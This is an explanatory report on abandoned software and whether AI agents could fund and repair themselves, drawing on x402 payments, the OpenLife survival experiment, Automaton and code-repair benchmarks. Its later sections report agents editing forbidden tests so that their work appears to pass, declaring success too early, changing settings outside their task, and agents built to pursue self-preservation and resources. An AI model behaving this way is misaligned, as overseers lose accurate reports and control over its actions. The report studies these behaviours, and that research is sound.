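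One bucket had apparently belonged to a large antivirus company. Linux machines were still requesting updates to the company's software from it through the system's standard update tool, which typically runs on a schedule. Before watchTowr registered the name, each request would have returned an error because the bucket didn't exist. The storage was gone, but the organisations that owned the machines were still paying for everything else. In *Delivering Malware Through Abandoned Amazon S3 Buckets*, Schneier presumes that the projects whose software made such requests didn't realise the buckets were gone.

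Eight million requests could come from a fairly small number of machines. A program that checks for updates every hour makes 1,440 requests in 60 days, so about 5,600 such programs would be enough. Some of the requests came from people's web browsers. watchTowr looked for buckets connected with governments, large companies and popular software, so its results don't show what happens to a typical deleted bucket.

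In this case, the storage had been abandoned, but many of the machines that requested files from it probably had administrators who used them every day and had never noticed one failing update among dozens that worked.

### Running without working

An update tool that fails every night is still running, but it no longer achieves anything. A program has stopped when its code no longer executes, and has stopped working when its code still executes but the result is missing, wrong or useless. The difference hardly matters for some purposes, since a backup job that runs every night and saves nothing is as useless as one that has stopped. It matters a lot for cost and security, because a failing program still uses electricity and can still accept a harmful file from whoever takes over the address it contacts.

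PlugX falls between the two. Its copies kept spreading and moving files onto USB drives, as their authors intended, but the server they reported to was gone.

The size of the gap is known for one group of programs. Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, tested 927 biology web tools that had appeared in a journal's annual special issues between 2003 and 2009. They tried to run each tool on example data, as well as loading its page:

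| Result | Share of tools |
|---|---|
| Completely unavailable | 9% |
| Page loaded, but the tool failed | 13% |
| Page loaded, but the researchers had no fair way to test the tool | 33% |
| Tool worked | 45% |

Among the tools they could test, more than one in five didn't work even though their pages loaded normally. A check that only loaded the page would have missed all of these failures. Kern and colleagues used that kind of check and accept that their availability figures are an upper limit. Schultheiss and colleagues note that a user can't tell why a tool has failed, but think a maintainer would spot the problem from a sudden drop in computer use.

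The journal had high standards, so a random collection of web tools would probably do worse. In a survey that 274 of the scientists answered, 24% of tools had no plan for maintenance after their developers left.

### Why the counts mislead

Programs that stop leave few traces. The host deletes the files, the domain name lapses, and the owner, if there is one, seldom writes about it. Moltbook is unusual because an agent's old posts stay visible after it goes silent. Elsewhere, a researcher who starts from the programs that exist today will miss most of those that have stopped and overestimate how long programs last.

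Programs that keep running are also easy to miss, which biases the count the other way. If an abandoned script works perfectly and somebody else pays for the machine, no one has a reason to investigate. Nobody knew how many copies of PlugX were still running until two people bought an internet address for $7. Owners discovered the comatose servers when they installed monitoring software, and watchTowr discovered the requests for deleted storage when it registered the names.

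The two biases don't simply cancel out. Suppose people have abandoned 1,000 programs, of which 800 have stopped and 200 are still running. If researchers hear of 2% of the stopped programs and 10% of those still running, they will know of 16 that stopped and 20 that are running, and will conclude that 44% stop. If the rates are swapped, they will know of 80 that stopped and four that are running, and will conclude that 95% stop. These numbers are invented, but both errors seem possible. Counts that begin with a published list or a complete archive are less prone to these errors than collections of anecdotes.

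Even a perfect survey of the programs running today would overstate how long a typical abandoned program lasts. Suppose that owners abandon the same number of programs every month, and that half of these last one month and half last five years. Once the numbers had settled, the survey would find 60 long-lived programs for each short-lived one, so about 98% would be long-lived. Data centres could therefore be full of forgotten servers even if half of all abandoned programs stopped within a month.

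Unattended programs that run for a long time probably have few dependencies that need a separate payment or renewal. A script on an office server is one example if its access key has no expiry date and it calls nothing outside the building. Another is a program on a blockchain, where whoever calls the program pays for that run. A small bot on a rented host probably stops sooner, unless the host receives the owner's new card numbers. Moltbook's agents belonged to a third group, whose owners were usually close at hand and could lose interest.

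## Whether AI agents can pay their own bills

Many abandoned programs probably stop because the owner's card fails and nobody enters a new one. An AI agent could in principle avoid this by holding its own money, paying for whatever it runs on, and earning more before the money runs out. As of late 2026, an agent can easily hold money and can pay a growing number of services. Earning enough is much harder, and the recorded earnings are tiny.

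An agent usually holds money in a cryptocurrency wallet, which is essentially a secret key. Anyone with the key can move the money without proving their identity, so a program can have a wallet as easily as a person can. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper about agents that might one day fund themselves, that the blockchain's own rules give nobody a way to disable such a wallet. But agents generally pay in stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a dollar, and the company that issues a stablecoin can usually freeze the coins at a particular address.

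### Paying through x402

The best-known way for an agent to spend from a wallet is x402, a payment standard that began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It is named after the web's error code 402, "Payment Required". According to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), web standards reserved this code for future use in 1997, and it went unused until Coinbase adopted it in May 2025.

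Suppose an agent wants an answer from a language model, and the answer costs two cents. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* breaks the payment into eleven steps, which come down to these:

1. The agent sends an ordinary request.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the price, the currency, the blockchain network and the address to pay.
3. The agent's wallet software writes out a payment of two cents and signs it with the secret key.
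4. The agent sends the same request again with the signed payment attached.
5. The server checks the payment, either by itself or through a facilitator, a company that verifies and settles payments for others. If the payment is invalid, the agent gets another 402.
6. The server prepares the answer, and the facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and waits for confirmation.
7. The server delivers the answer with a receipt.

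No person takes part in the payment. The agent also needs no account, session or API key with the seller, according to Cloudflare's *x402*, so it has one fewer credential that can expire.

A company with permission to charge an owner's card can keep doing so until the card expires or the bank replaces it. An x402 signature authorizes a single transfer of a stated amount and creates no subscription or lasting approval, according to Fireblocks' *x402 concepts*. The wallet key that signs these transfers has no expiry date, so the agent can keep paying as long as the wallet has money.

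An agent that pays through x402 doesn't get the grace period that companies billing by card usually allow. The server requires a valid payment before it provides anything, so an agent with an empty wallet fails at its next request. An abandoned agent with $20 in its wallet could easily stop sooner than an abandoned script whose owner's card expired yesterday.

The Linux Foundation (2026) took over the x402 standard in July with 40 member organisations, including Visa and Mastercard, and describes it as covering cards as well as stablecoins. An agent that paid by card through x402 would still depend on the cardholder and the card's expiry date.

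Some rival standards would be even less use to an abandoned agent, because they rely on a user who wants something. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) compares x402 with three others. Google's AP2 verifies that a user has authorised an agent's purchase, and ACP, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, lets people buy things during a conversation with an assistant.

### How much money changes hands

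An agent can already buy what it needs most, which is model inference (calls to a language model). Inference was the largest category of x402 purchase in figures from the research company Chainalysis, which FintecDaily reported in October 2026. On Base, the network that carries most of this traffic, 87% of payments were for ten cents or less.

The totals are hard to interpret. Hodge counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million across three networks, but found that most of the volume didn't come from agents and much of it wasn't commerce. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted figure of about $15 million since May 2025. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that the number of payments isn't a reliable measure of adoption, because an interested party can manufacture payments.

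The most useful figures on whether an agent could support itself by selling to other agents come from Bitquery, a company that analyses blockchain data. It found $2.6 billion of payments in August 2026, nearly 90% of it through a single contract that moves money between blockchains. Agents on Base and Polygon made about 70% of the payments, but these totalled only about $57,000, or less than half a cent each. If all of that had been income for agents that cost $15 a day to run, it would have covered the costs of about 120 agents for the month.

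ASPERN's dashboard *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* counted 39,843 addresses that had ever made an agent payment. Of these, 19,701 had paid only once, while 446 never stopped paying and made 87% of all the payments. Some of those 446 could be durable, unattended programs, but an address doesn't show whether anyone is monitoring the program that uses it.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues set out what an agent must achieve to fund itself. Over some period, such as a day or a week, its expected revenue has to be at least equal to its full operating cost:

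E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The table explains the cost terms, with invented daily amounts for a small agent.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C_inf | Inference, the calls to the agent's own model | $10.00 |
| C_tool | Other paid tools and APIs | $2.00 |
| C_cloud | Rented computing and storage | $0.50 |
| C_tx | Fees for cryptocurrency transactions | $0.50 |
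| C_retry | Calls wasted on failures and repeated attempts | $2.00 |
| Total | | $15.00 |

Suppose this agent sells short research answers for five cents each, and each costs two cents to produce. The agent keeps three cents per sale, so it needs 500 sales a day, compared with 300 if the answers cost nothing to produce.

The condition concerns averages, so meeting it doesn't guarantee survival. An agent that costs $15 a day, starts with $600 and wins a $450 job once a month on average would break even over time. But its starting money lasts only 40 days, and if jobs arrive at random, there is about a 26% chance that none arrives in that time. An agent that only breaks even will eventually have a period of low income that its savings can't cover, so it needs a surplus or a very large reserve to last.

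Evaluations often measure only what agents earn or only what they spend. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive test measures both. They cite a report of an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At nearly $29 a day, that would cover a $15 daily budget almost twice over, but it was a single week, and the agent may have spent more than it earned. They also mention a system that costs about a dollar an hour, which they consider very low. Running it around the clock would cost $24 a day.

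An agent that pays its own bills still runs on a particular host or through an account tied to someone's identity, which Qu and colleagues call a "choke point". If the host shuts the machine down or closes the account, the agent stops, however much money is in its wallet.

### Six agents with $600 each

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test of whether agents can pay their own bills, a Japanese experiment that began in March 2026. The researchers ran six agents on the open internet with no assigned task except to keep going. Each agent started with $600. Every call to its model reduced the balance, and the researchers treated an empty balance as death.

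Of the six agents, Sami and uro ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, liv and ne on Gemini 3.1 Pro, an agent called "me" on GPT-5.4, and nyx on a local copy of Gemma 4 26B. All six were built on OpenClaw, the program that wakes an agent on a schedule. Each had a long-term memory and could rewrite the files that described its aims and character.

The agent sami's schedule at first woke it every five minutes, day and night, and most of a day's budget went on waking, finding nothing to do and going back to sleep. *Week 1*, the agent's own account (sami openlife, 2026), puts the share at 85%. The researchers lengthened the interval, but in a post from its fourth day sami still gave the cost of each start as $0.73. Fourteen starts that day cost $10.22, about half of what the agent could afford per day if $600 had to last a month. At that price, waking once an hour would cost $17.52 a day before the agent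 did any work.

None of the six agents earned enough to keep running before its money ran out. The researchers gave each agent $15 a day from 9 May, which they called a basic income. Their account covers about twelve weeks and ends in mid-June, when the agents were still running.

An agent first earned money by itself near the end of that period. Sami had gathered its essays into a short book, *Living AI: 20 Essays*, and put it on sale. In mid-June a stranger bought a copy for $5, and Sami learned of the sale about a day later. The $5 covered eight hours of Sami's running costs, which were $15 a day.

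Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. The agents weren't yet good at sustained work that nobody had assigned, and they had almost no way to earn money online. Sign-up forms, phone checks and puzzles meant to keep out bots are all designed for human customers.

The early results are also harder to judge because, under OpenClaw's standard instructions, the agents had no independent goals and weren't supposed to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers removed these restrictions only in late April, so Sami spent its first month trying to earn money under them. The restrictions probably discouraged some attempts, but they can't fully explain the low earnings. Sami looked for paid work from its first days anyway, and the agents' income stayed negligible after the change even though they became much more active.

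People also helped the agents by creating accounts, repairing failures, making changes the agents requested and adding new software throughout the experiment, though they didn't direct the agents' daily behaviour. An abandoned agent would have no such help, so OpenLife is an easier test of survival than an abandoned agent would face.

The test measures whether agents can earn money more than whether they can pay bills. *What $15 a Day Buys You*, a post by samiopenlife on Sami's blog, describes the allowance as credit for model calls that resets at 7 a.m. Tokyo time. The researchers presumably held the accounts with the model companies and paid the real bills. If so, a failed card at their end could have stopped an agent that still had hundreds of dollars in its budget.

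### Sami's own accounts

Sami's blog gives more detail on which sources brought in no money, and some of its figures differ from the researchers'. On day 58, the agent reported a budget of $15 a day, with $870 spent and $50 earned. Three weeks later, samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* gave the budget as $30 a day and total spending as $2,370.

Both totals are the number of days multiplied by the daily rate, so neither records actual spending. If Sami used up its $600 by 9 May and then received $15 a day, as the researchers' account suggests, it would have spent about $1,100 by day 79, less than half the blog's figure. An agent that starts each session with no memory and relies on notes about its past could easily have applied a new or mistaken rate to the whole period.

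The $50 also seems to contradict the claim that the $5 book sale was the first self-earned income. According to the blog, the $50 came in the second week, when Sami built a bot called Mention Guardian for an early client. Masumori and colleagues count only income from outside the tasks they assigned, so they may have arranged this job themselves. Even if the $50 counts, it covers a little over three days at $15 a day.

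The blog lists five ways Sami tried to earn money, all of which failed within about 40 days. The developer site dev.to banned the account after about a month of regular posting and gave no reason. Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, suspended another account, and Qiita limited how often Sami could post. ClawGig listed the agent, but no jobs came. NEAR Agent Market, a marketplace where agents bid for work, rejected every bid.

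*Where Can an AI Agent Actually Earn Money in 2026?* (sami openlife, 2026) describes Sami's first attempt on that marketplace, a bid for a $5 writing job. The site rejected the bid because Sami had no payout account, as nobody had activated its wallet. The marketplace was also very small, with 931 agents and $16,300 of total business across 2,700 jobs. Shared equally, that would have come to $17.50 per agent, enough for a little over one day.

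Bounties, which are rewards for fixing problems in public code, also drew many competitors. By its fourth day sami had submitted four fixes, each competing with at least 30 other entries, and nobody had reviewed any of them after two days.

samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells* reports eleven book sales by 12 August, worth $55. The same reader bought all of the first three volumes, according to samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Third One Sells*. Sami would have needed about $900 for the 60 days between the first sale and the eleventh, so the books covered roughly 6% of its costs. Writing more would probably not have covered the rest, since Sami had already produced 295 essays by 14 July (samiopenlife, 2026, *The Agent in the Paper Is Not Me*).

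Sami also didn't run the shop alone. Masumori set up the files, payment processing and storefront for the fourth volume because the agent couldn't. When someone paid $5, the money went through the system Masumori had set up.

### The story that one agent survived

A more dramatic version of the experiment circulated later in the year. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a research team gave six agents $600 each and left them unattended; five ran out of money and shut down, while the sixth, Sami, kept running by working for itself. The article cautions that it relies on a single thread on X.

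None of the six agents, including Sami, could support itself on its earnings, and from May the researchers kept them all running with a daily allowance. In mid-June all six were still posting on X, and one of them, uro, had composed more than a thousand pieces of music. *What It's Like to Be Given Seven Minutes* (samiopenlife, 2026) confirms that Sami was still running on 11 August. By then Sami had earned about $105 in total, including $50 from one job. On the researchers' figures, it had cost about $2,000, if the $15 daily allowance continued into August.

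The team also stayed involved. It monitored the agents, controlled their resources and could halt any of them. The article says Sami searched for bounties and bid for jobs, but it reports no income from these efforts apart from the $50 job and the books.

The mistake matters for estimates of how long abandoned agents last, because in the false version one agent in six supports itself for five months without help, while none did so in the real experiment.

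### Automaton and the Build or Die graveyard

Other projects have made survival the explicit aim. In February 2026 a developer known as Sigil announced Automaton, free software for running an agent that has to pay for its own computing. According to the project's guide, Conway Research's *Automaton*, the agent creates a wallet when it first starts, uses it to get an API key, and begins work on an instruction from its creator.

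The agent adjusts its behaviour to its balance. With plenty of money, it uses a leading model and wakes often. When the balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. When the balance becomes critical, it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any source of revenue, and it stops if the balance reaches zero.

An agent can run much longer if it spends less as its balance falls. Suppose an agent has $60 and normally spends $15 a day, which would last four days. If it cuts its spending to $3 a day once the balance reaches $30, it lasts two days at the normal rate and ten more at the lower rate, or twelve in all. But an agent that saves money by using a weaker model and running for fewer hours is probably worse at finding work when it most needs the income.

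The guide describes Automaton as the first AI that can earn its own existence without needing a human. It lists no earnings for any agent, and it includes a command that lets the creator add money. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026), written a few days after the announcement, said that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud, the service behind Automaton, worked at any meaningful scale. Conway Cloud rents servers and models for stablecoins and requires no human account, so an agent can avoid identity checks, but it depends on one small supplier. If Conway Cloud closed, as Heroku's free plans and Glitch did, an automaton would stop even if it had money in its wallet.

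Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected that agents like these lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. Christopher shared some of his doubts but wanted to see the idea tested in controlled settings.

A site called Build or Die, where people pay a deposit to run an agent under similar pressure, does keep a record of failures. build or die's *The Graveyard* listed 66 stopped agents in May 2026, each with a short epitaph. The first page shows 20 of them:

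| Label | Agents | Wake-ups before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Budget exhausted | 6 | 152 to 950 |
| User killed | 5 | 7 to 239 |
| No label | 9 | 5 to 653 |

The agents with no recorded cause all stopped by 23 March, and those with one all stopped on or after 21 April, so the site probably began recording causes between those dates. Users ended nearly half of the agents with a recorded cause, although the site's introduction says that the agents stopped when the deposit ran out.

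The epitaphs in the graveyard mention hardly any income. One agent woke 950 times to offer a service that nobody called. Another answered five free calls and had "zero external revenue". A third spent $2.61 on a site that was supposed to pay people $5 for watching advertisements. The epitaphs are partly jokes and don't give full accounts. The graveyard also leaves out agents that were still running, so it can't show what share of all agents covered their costs.

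Craft's *I am an autonomous AI agent. 10 weeks. 2 sales. $54*, another self-published account, describes an agent whose owner gave it a real business and real credentials. The credentials got it past the identity checks that troubled Sami, but it still made only two sales in ten weeks, which brought in $54, or about 77 cents a day. Sami's books had brought in almost exactly the same total by mid-August.

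### Whether newer models would earn more

OpenLife's models date from the first half of 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. No published trial seems to have given late-2026 models money and left them to cover their own running costs, so how much better they would do is unknown.

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as animation and architectural design. Qu and colleagues cite a success rate of 2.5% for a leading agent, but that result is from 2025 and is a poor guide to today's agents. Even a current score would only partly show whether agents can pay their own bills, because the index supplies the projects, and an agent on its own also has to find clients, win their trust and get paid. Masumori and colleagues found that models that are competent at solving problems they are given are markedly worse at finding problems whose solution would keep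 them running.

Better models should improve an agent's work and judgment more than its access to banks and platforms. A more capable Sami might have written a book that sold hundreds of copies, or spotted which bounties were worth the effort. It would still have had no bank account or identity documents, and dev.to might still have banned it. How much newer models would earn therefore depends on which obstacle mattered more, and OpenLife can't separate their effects.

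A simulation gives a hint of whether AI agents could pay their own bills if no website could ban them and payment were automatic. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put GPT and DeepSeek agents into small artificial worlds with these conditions, six agents to a world. Every agent began with 38 units of energy and lost three units a day plus 0.08 for each model call. There were three computer-security puzzles each day, and a correct answer earned 14, 22 or 34 units.

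Across the 12 worlds in the main experiment, the agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units. Staying alive required about 3,840 units at the stated rates, so their work covered roughly a quarter of what they needed. A typical agent's starting energy would have lasted about eight days without any income, and the agents survived an average of 11 of the 25 days.

The three puzzles were worth 70 units a day, more than enough to cover the 29 or so that six agents spent. But the agents submitted only 89 answers across the 12 worlds, which could have offered as many as 900 puzzles. This suggests that access to paid work wouldn't have been enough for these agents. The result depends heavily on the difficulty of the puzzles and on prices that the researchers chose, and a model that solved most of the puzzles would have had energy to spare.

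### Paying without earning

An agent doesn't have to earn if somebody leaves it enough money. OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day comes to $5,475 a year. An investment that yields 4% a year produces that much from

$5,475 / 0.04 = $136,875

so an owner who set aside about $137,000 could in principle fund such an agent indefinitely. This is a lot for a hobby, but people leave larger sums to universities and animal shelters.

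| What runs | Cost per year | Sum needed at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple script on a $5-a-month server | $60 | $1,500 |
| Agent at $1 a day | $365 | $9,125 |
| Agent at $15 a day | $5,475 | $136,875 |
| Agent at $30 a day | $10,950 | $273,750 |

An ordinary script is far cheaper to endow than an agent, because it doesn't pay to think.

The sum also depends on how prices change. If costs grow at a rate g each year and the investment yields r, the amount needed is the first year's cost divided by (r − g). The $15-a-day agent needs $273,750 if its costs rise by 2% a year, twice what it would need if they stayed constant. If they fall by 10% a year, it needs only about $39,000. Inference has been getting cheaper, so the lower figure may be closer for some years. But much of the saving comes from newer models, and the agent would have to switch to them by itself.

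A brokerage account also needs a legal owner, and when the owner dies the account normally passes to the heirs, who may prefer to spend the money on something else. A trust could pay the agent's bills, but a person or company would have to manage it as trustee, so the agent would no longer be fully abandoned. A stablecoin in a wallet needs no trustee, but it generally earns no interest unless the agent lends it out and risks losing it.

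Even without earning interest, $136,875 in a wallet would cover $15 a day for 25 years. The retired Claude models lasted between 12 and 25 months, so an agent tied to one model would stop with more than nine tenths of its money unspent.

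## Whether AI agents can repair what breaks

An agent with plenty of money can still stop when a service it uses changes. An ordinary script can't respond to the change, but an agent can read the error message, look up the new documentation and rewrite its own code. This helps only if the program needs new code, and many abandoned programs stop with nothing wrong in their code.

### Three kinds of breakage

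An agent can fix some breakages by changing code, for example when a web address is out of date or a library has renamed a function. Others need a renewal, which an agent can make if its owner has given it the authority and the means. The rest need the consent of a person or a company, for example when a service requires a phone number, requires agreement to new terms, or has banned the account.

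| What goes wrong | What would fix it | Kind of repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of XGBoost numbers classes from 0 | Renumbering the classes | New code |
| Anthropic retires the model an agent uses | Changing the model's name and perhaps its settings | New code |
| A website's certificate expires | A new certificate | Renewal |
| A prepaid hosting balance runs out | A payment from the agent's wallet | Renewal |
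| Twitter moves bots to new plans | Signing up for a plan and generating keys | Consent |
| npm requires approval of each new version | A maintainer's second proof of identity | Consent |
| Discord won't let a bot read messages | A different decision by Discord | Consent |

A provider can make a fault harder to repair automatically. Once GitHub stops npm tokens from creating their own replacements, for example, a maintainer will have to log in for a renewal that a script could have made. A fault can also become easier to fix. Google required a billing account before it would supply maps to Mark Sample's shark bot, and an agent couldn't have opened one by itself. But open maps would have worked too, so an agent could have rewritten the code that fetched the picture.

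### Tests of code repair

Researchers have tested whether agents can repair several kinds of breakage. *DepRepair* (2026) and *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) used projects that stop working when one of their libraries changes. *RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used old projects that no longer run on current software. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) and *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) planted faults in live applications, such as a wrong network port or a database with too few connections.

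| Test | Month in 2026 | Cases | Best success rate | Models include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | May | 90 live faults | 79% | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| *DepRepair* | July | 95 library changes | 87% | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | July | 193 old Python projects | 50% | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Luo and colleagues | August | 203 library updates | 49% | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 |
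| Fu and colleagues | October | 20 live faults | 64% | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks and the scoring differ. An older result from *MigrateLib* (2025) shows how much the scoring matters. When GPT-4o replaced one Python library with another, 94% of its attempts contained at least one correct change, but only 57% were entirely correct. A partly correct repair helps little if the script stops at the first error.

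Luo and colleagues started from 4,660 updates that bots had proposed on GitHub and people had merged. They kept 203 that broke the project and required a person to change its code. In one, a file-finding library called glob had renamed the function that the project used. To make sure the update caused the failure, the researchers checked that each project worked before it, failed after it, and worked again with the person's repair. They also checked that the repair didn't pass without the update.

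Each agent had an hour and was told which library to update. GPT-5.5 completed 100 of the 203 tasks in its best set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 88 and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 57. Agents often fixed only some of the affected files. When told to read the migration guide, search the whole project and test the result, GPT-5.5 completed 15% more tasks, or about 115.

More documentation doesn't always help. In *DepRepair*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex fixed 87% of the cases with minimal context but only 74% when it also received the library's raw list of changes. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 81% to 58%. An abandoned agent would have to find the relevant change in such a list on its own.

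These rates probably understate what the best agents can do now. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten recent models small changes to make in 140 Python projects, each with a written specification. Every model completed between 93% and 97% of the changes when it started from working code written by people. When the agents built on their own earlier code, Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, completed 66%, and Claude Opus 5.5, from September, completed 84%. Nobody seems to have published results for these newer models on the broken library updates.

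### Repairs that don't last

A repair can pass its tests and still fail in use. Lin and colleagues examined 34 abandoned Python projects whose tests passed after an agent had worked on them. Only 22 of the projects worked in realistic use, and only 12 had a repair that addressed the original fault without causing a new one that the researchers could find.

Some agents had passed the tests by editing them, which their instructions forbade. When the researchers undid those edits, the four models that ran in Claude Code lost between 38% and 53% of their apparent successes. The agents could often have done better without editing the tests. Kimi K2.5 fixed 23% of the projects once its test edits were undone, but 42% when the researchers blocked such edits from the start. A failing test may be an abandoned agent's only sign of trouble, so an agent that edits the test can prevent itself from detecting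 the fault.

Fu and colleagues checked whether AI agents' repairs to live applications lasted. After the agent finished, they kept sending traffic to the application, then restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of the time.

Agents often failed even after making the right changes. In 1,638 of 2,967 runs, they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those runs passed. In about half of those that failed, the agent declared success before the application had recovered, perhaps because a backlog of work was still waiting. In most of the other failures, the agent broke a safety rule, often by changing something that was already right.

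An attempt cost $3.28 on average with GPT-6 Astra and $2 with Claude Opus 5.5, so an agent that can afford $15 a day could easily pay for a few repairs a year. The highest reasoning setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest but raised the pass rate only from 39% to 44%.

### Noticing a fault alone

In all five tests, the agent starts work straight away on a known fault, with instructions to fix something or at least a set of failing tests. An abandoned agent first has to discover that something is wrong, possibly months after the change.

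Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) took away some of this help in *SRE-Marathon*. They put an agent in charge of a live application and woke it every two minutes. It could read its own notes and a list of automatic alerts, but nobody told it when a fault had begun. About 60 faults arrived within an hour, and each lasted between four and twelve minutes before the researchers removed it.

No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and the best performer was a fixed set of rules with no language model. In the test by Clark and colleagues, which gave agents one fault at a time, agents repaired between 40% and 79%. The best overall score in SRE-Marathon was 41 out of 100, with nearly all the points coming from linking alerts to a fault and finding the cause.

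The gap between the two tests has several causes besides the missing notification. Tian and colleagues used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and about six faults were active at once. When they gave one agent only five faults in a run, it handled 17% of them from start to finish, compared with none in the full test. A small bot might have one or two faults a year, with weeks to fix each, so 2.4% is far too low an estimate for it.

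In another way, the test was too easy. The agents had 44 alert rules for the application, and few hobby bots have that kind of monitoring. A silent failure produces no error. If a tweet collector treats a missing field as blank, for example, an agent would have to notice that the results had become implausible.

Delay can also make a repair harder, because other faults build up. The shark bot had four broken dependencies by the time Sample listed them. Heroku deleted its free customers' databases, so an agent that noticed late could have rewritten the code perfectly and still had no data.

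Frequent checks reduce the delay but cost money. The OpenLife agent Sami once paid $0.73 for each start, and at that price a daily check would cost $266 a year. It's cheaper to have a plain script watch for errors and start the agent only when it finds one, but this would miss failures that produce no error.

### Renewals and the authority to make them

Renewing a service usually takes less skill than repairing code. An ordinary program can renew a website's certificate. To renew a domain name, an agent needs a login or key for the registrar, a way to pay, and the renewal date. To top up a hosting balance, it needs access to the hosting account and money in a form the hosting company accepts.

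The main obstacle is how much authority the owner is willing to leave with the agent. Credentials that allow renewals often allow much more. For example, anyone with a registrar login may also be able to transfer the domain name to someone else. GitHub restricted npm tokens for a similar reason. An owner can limit the damage by giving the agent narrow permissions, but then the agent can't make renewals that require the permissions it lacks.

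Two studies give good reason to keep agents' permissions narrow. In 448 of the failed runs that Fu and colleagues examined, the agent had changed a setting outside the limits of its task. Masumori and colleagues report that liv, one of the six OpenLife agents, once ran a command with an API key from an unsolicited email without first finding out who had sent it. No serious harm followed, but an agent that also held the owner's registrar login would have put more at risk.

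The stored secrets can expire too. If a refresh token lapses, for example, the owner has to log in again. Many services also send confirmation codes to an email address or phone, so the agent's access may depend on a mailbox that the provider can delete for inactivity.

Authority to act for someone else generally ends when that person dies, even if every password still works. A registrar or bank that learns of the owner's death could therefore refuse a renewal the owner had planned years in advance.

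### When someone has to agree

Most of the recorded refusals concern identity and permission. OpenLife's agents ran into sign-up checks designed for people, and two sites shut Sami's accounts. Moltbook refused ChatBotKit's agent until its owner completed a verification step. Discord refused the share-price bot permission to read messages, even though the bot's owner was still available to request it.

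Better coding wouldn't have changed any of these outcomes. Services that ask for a phone number or identity document use it as evidence that a person is responsible for the account, and an abandoned agent can't honestly supply that evidence. The agent can ask for an exception, appeal against a ban or move to a service that accepts agents.

Some consent steps are easy to carry out but still need someone entitled to agree. An agent with Alan Levine's login might have been able to do everything he did to revive his Twitter bot in 2023. But if a service also requires the account's owner to accept new terms, the agent needs the owner's authority to accept them, and an owner who disappeared years earlier can't have read them.

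To handle such problems, one part of OpenLife built tools that an agent lacked and asked a human for anything it couldn't build. A seventh agent, kei, helped the other six with code, making changes under human supervision. An abandoned agent could send the same requests, but nobody would answer them.

### Faults that stop the repairer

An agent that looks after a website can replace an expired certificate the next day, because the expiry doesn't stop the agent from running. But if the company behind the agent's model retires that model, the agent can't work out a repair, because every call to the model returns an error. An empty wallet, a suspended host, a disabled schedule or an expired key to the model also leaves the agent unable to make repairs. The agent has to deal with each of these problems before it happens.

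Switching an agent to a new model can be one of the simplest repairs, perhaps a change to one line in a settings file. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, so an agent that checks the retirement page every week has about eight chances to make the switch. It also has to test the new model before the old one is retired, since the new one may return an error for a setting that worked with the old one. After the retirement, the agent can't make the switch itself because the model it runs on is no longer available.

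Running out of money is harder to anticipate than a published date, because the agent has to estimate what its work will cost. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BAGEN* with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four kinds of task. At every step, they asked each model how much more it would need to spend, or whether the task had become impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and task. When a run failed, the models usually recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

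Most of those tasks were short, and some had budgets of only a few thousand tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so the result may not apply to an agent that manages its money for months. If it does, an agent that started with $600 would notice the danger with about $120 left, enough for eight days at $15 a day. That might be enough time to cut its spending, but probably not to find its first customer.

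An owner can prepare for some of these faults by adding a plain program outside the agent, such as one that calls another company's model when the main model returns an error. As with a spare host, this works only if the two models are billed to different payment cards.

### How errors build up

Even an agent that repairs every fault it notices may slowly damage itself with mistakes it doesn't notice. Cuadron and Gupta tested this with 280 sequences of 20 changes each to real projects. The agent made each change in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous change. Hidden tests checked the code after every change, but the agent never saw the results.

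On average, the agents finished 51% of the sequences with every test passing. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67%. The fall from 95% on single changes looks dramatic, but much of it is ordinary arithmetic. If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each change right, its chance of getting 20 right in a row is

0.95^20 = 36%

The measured share of sequences with no mistakes was 39%, close to that figure. The 51% is higher because agents sometimes repaired earlier mistakes before the sequence ended.

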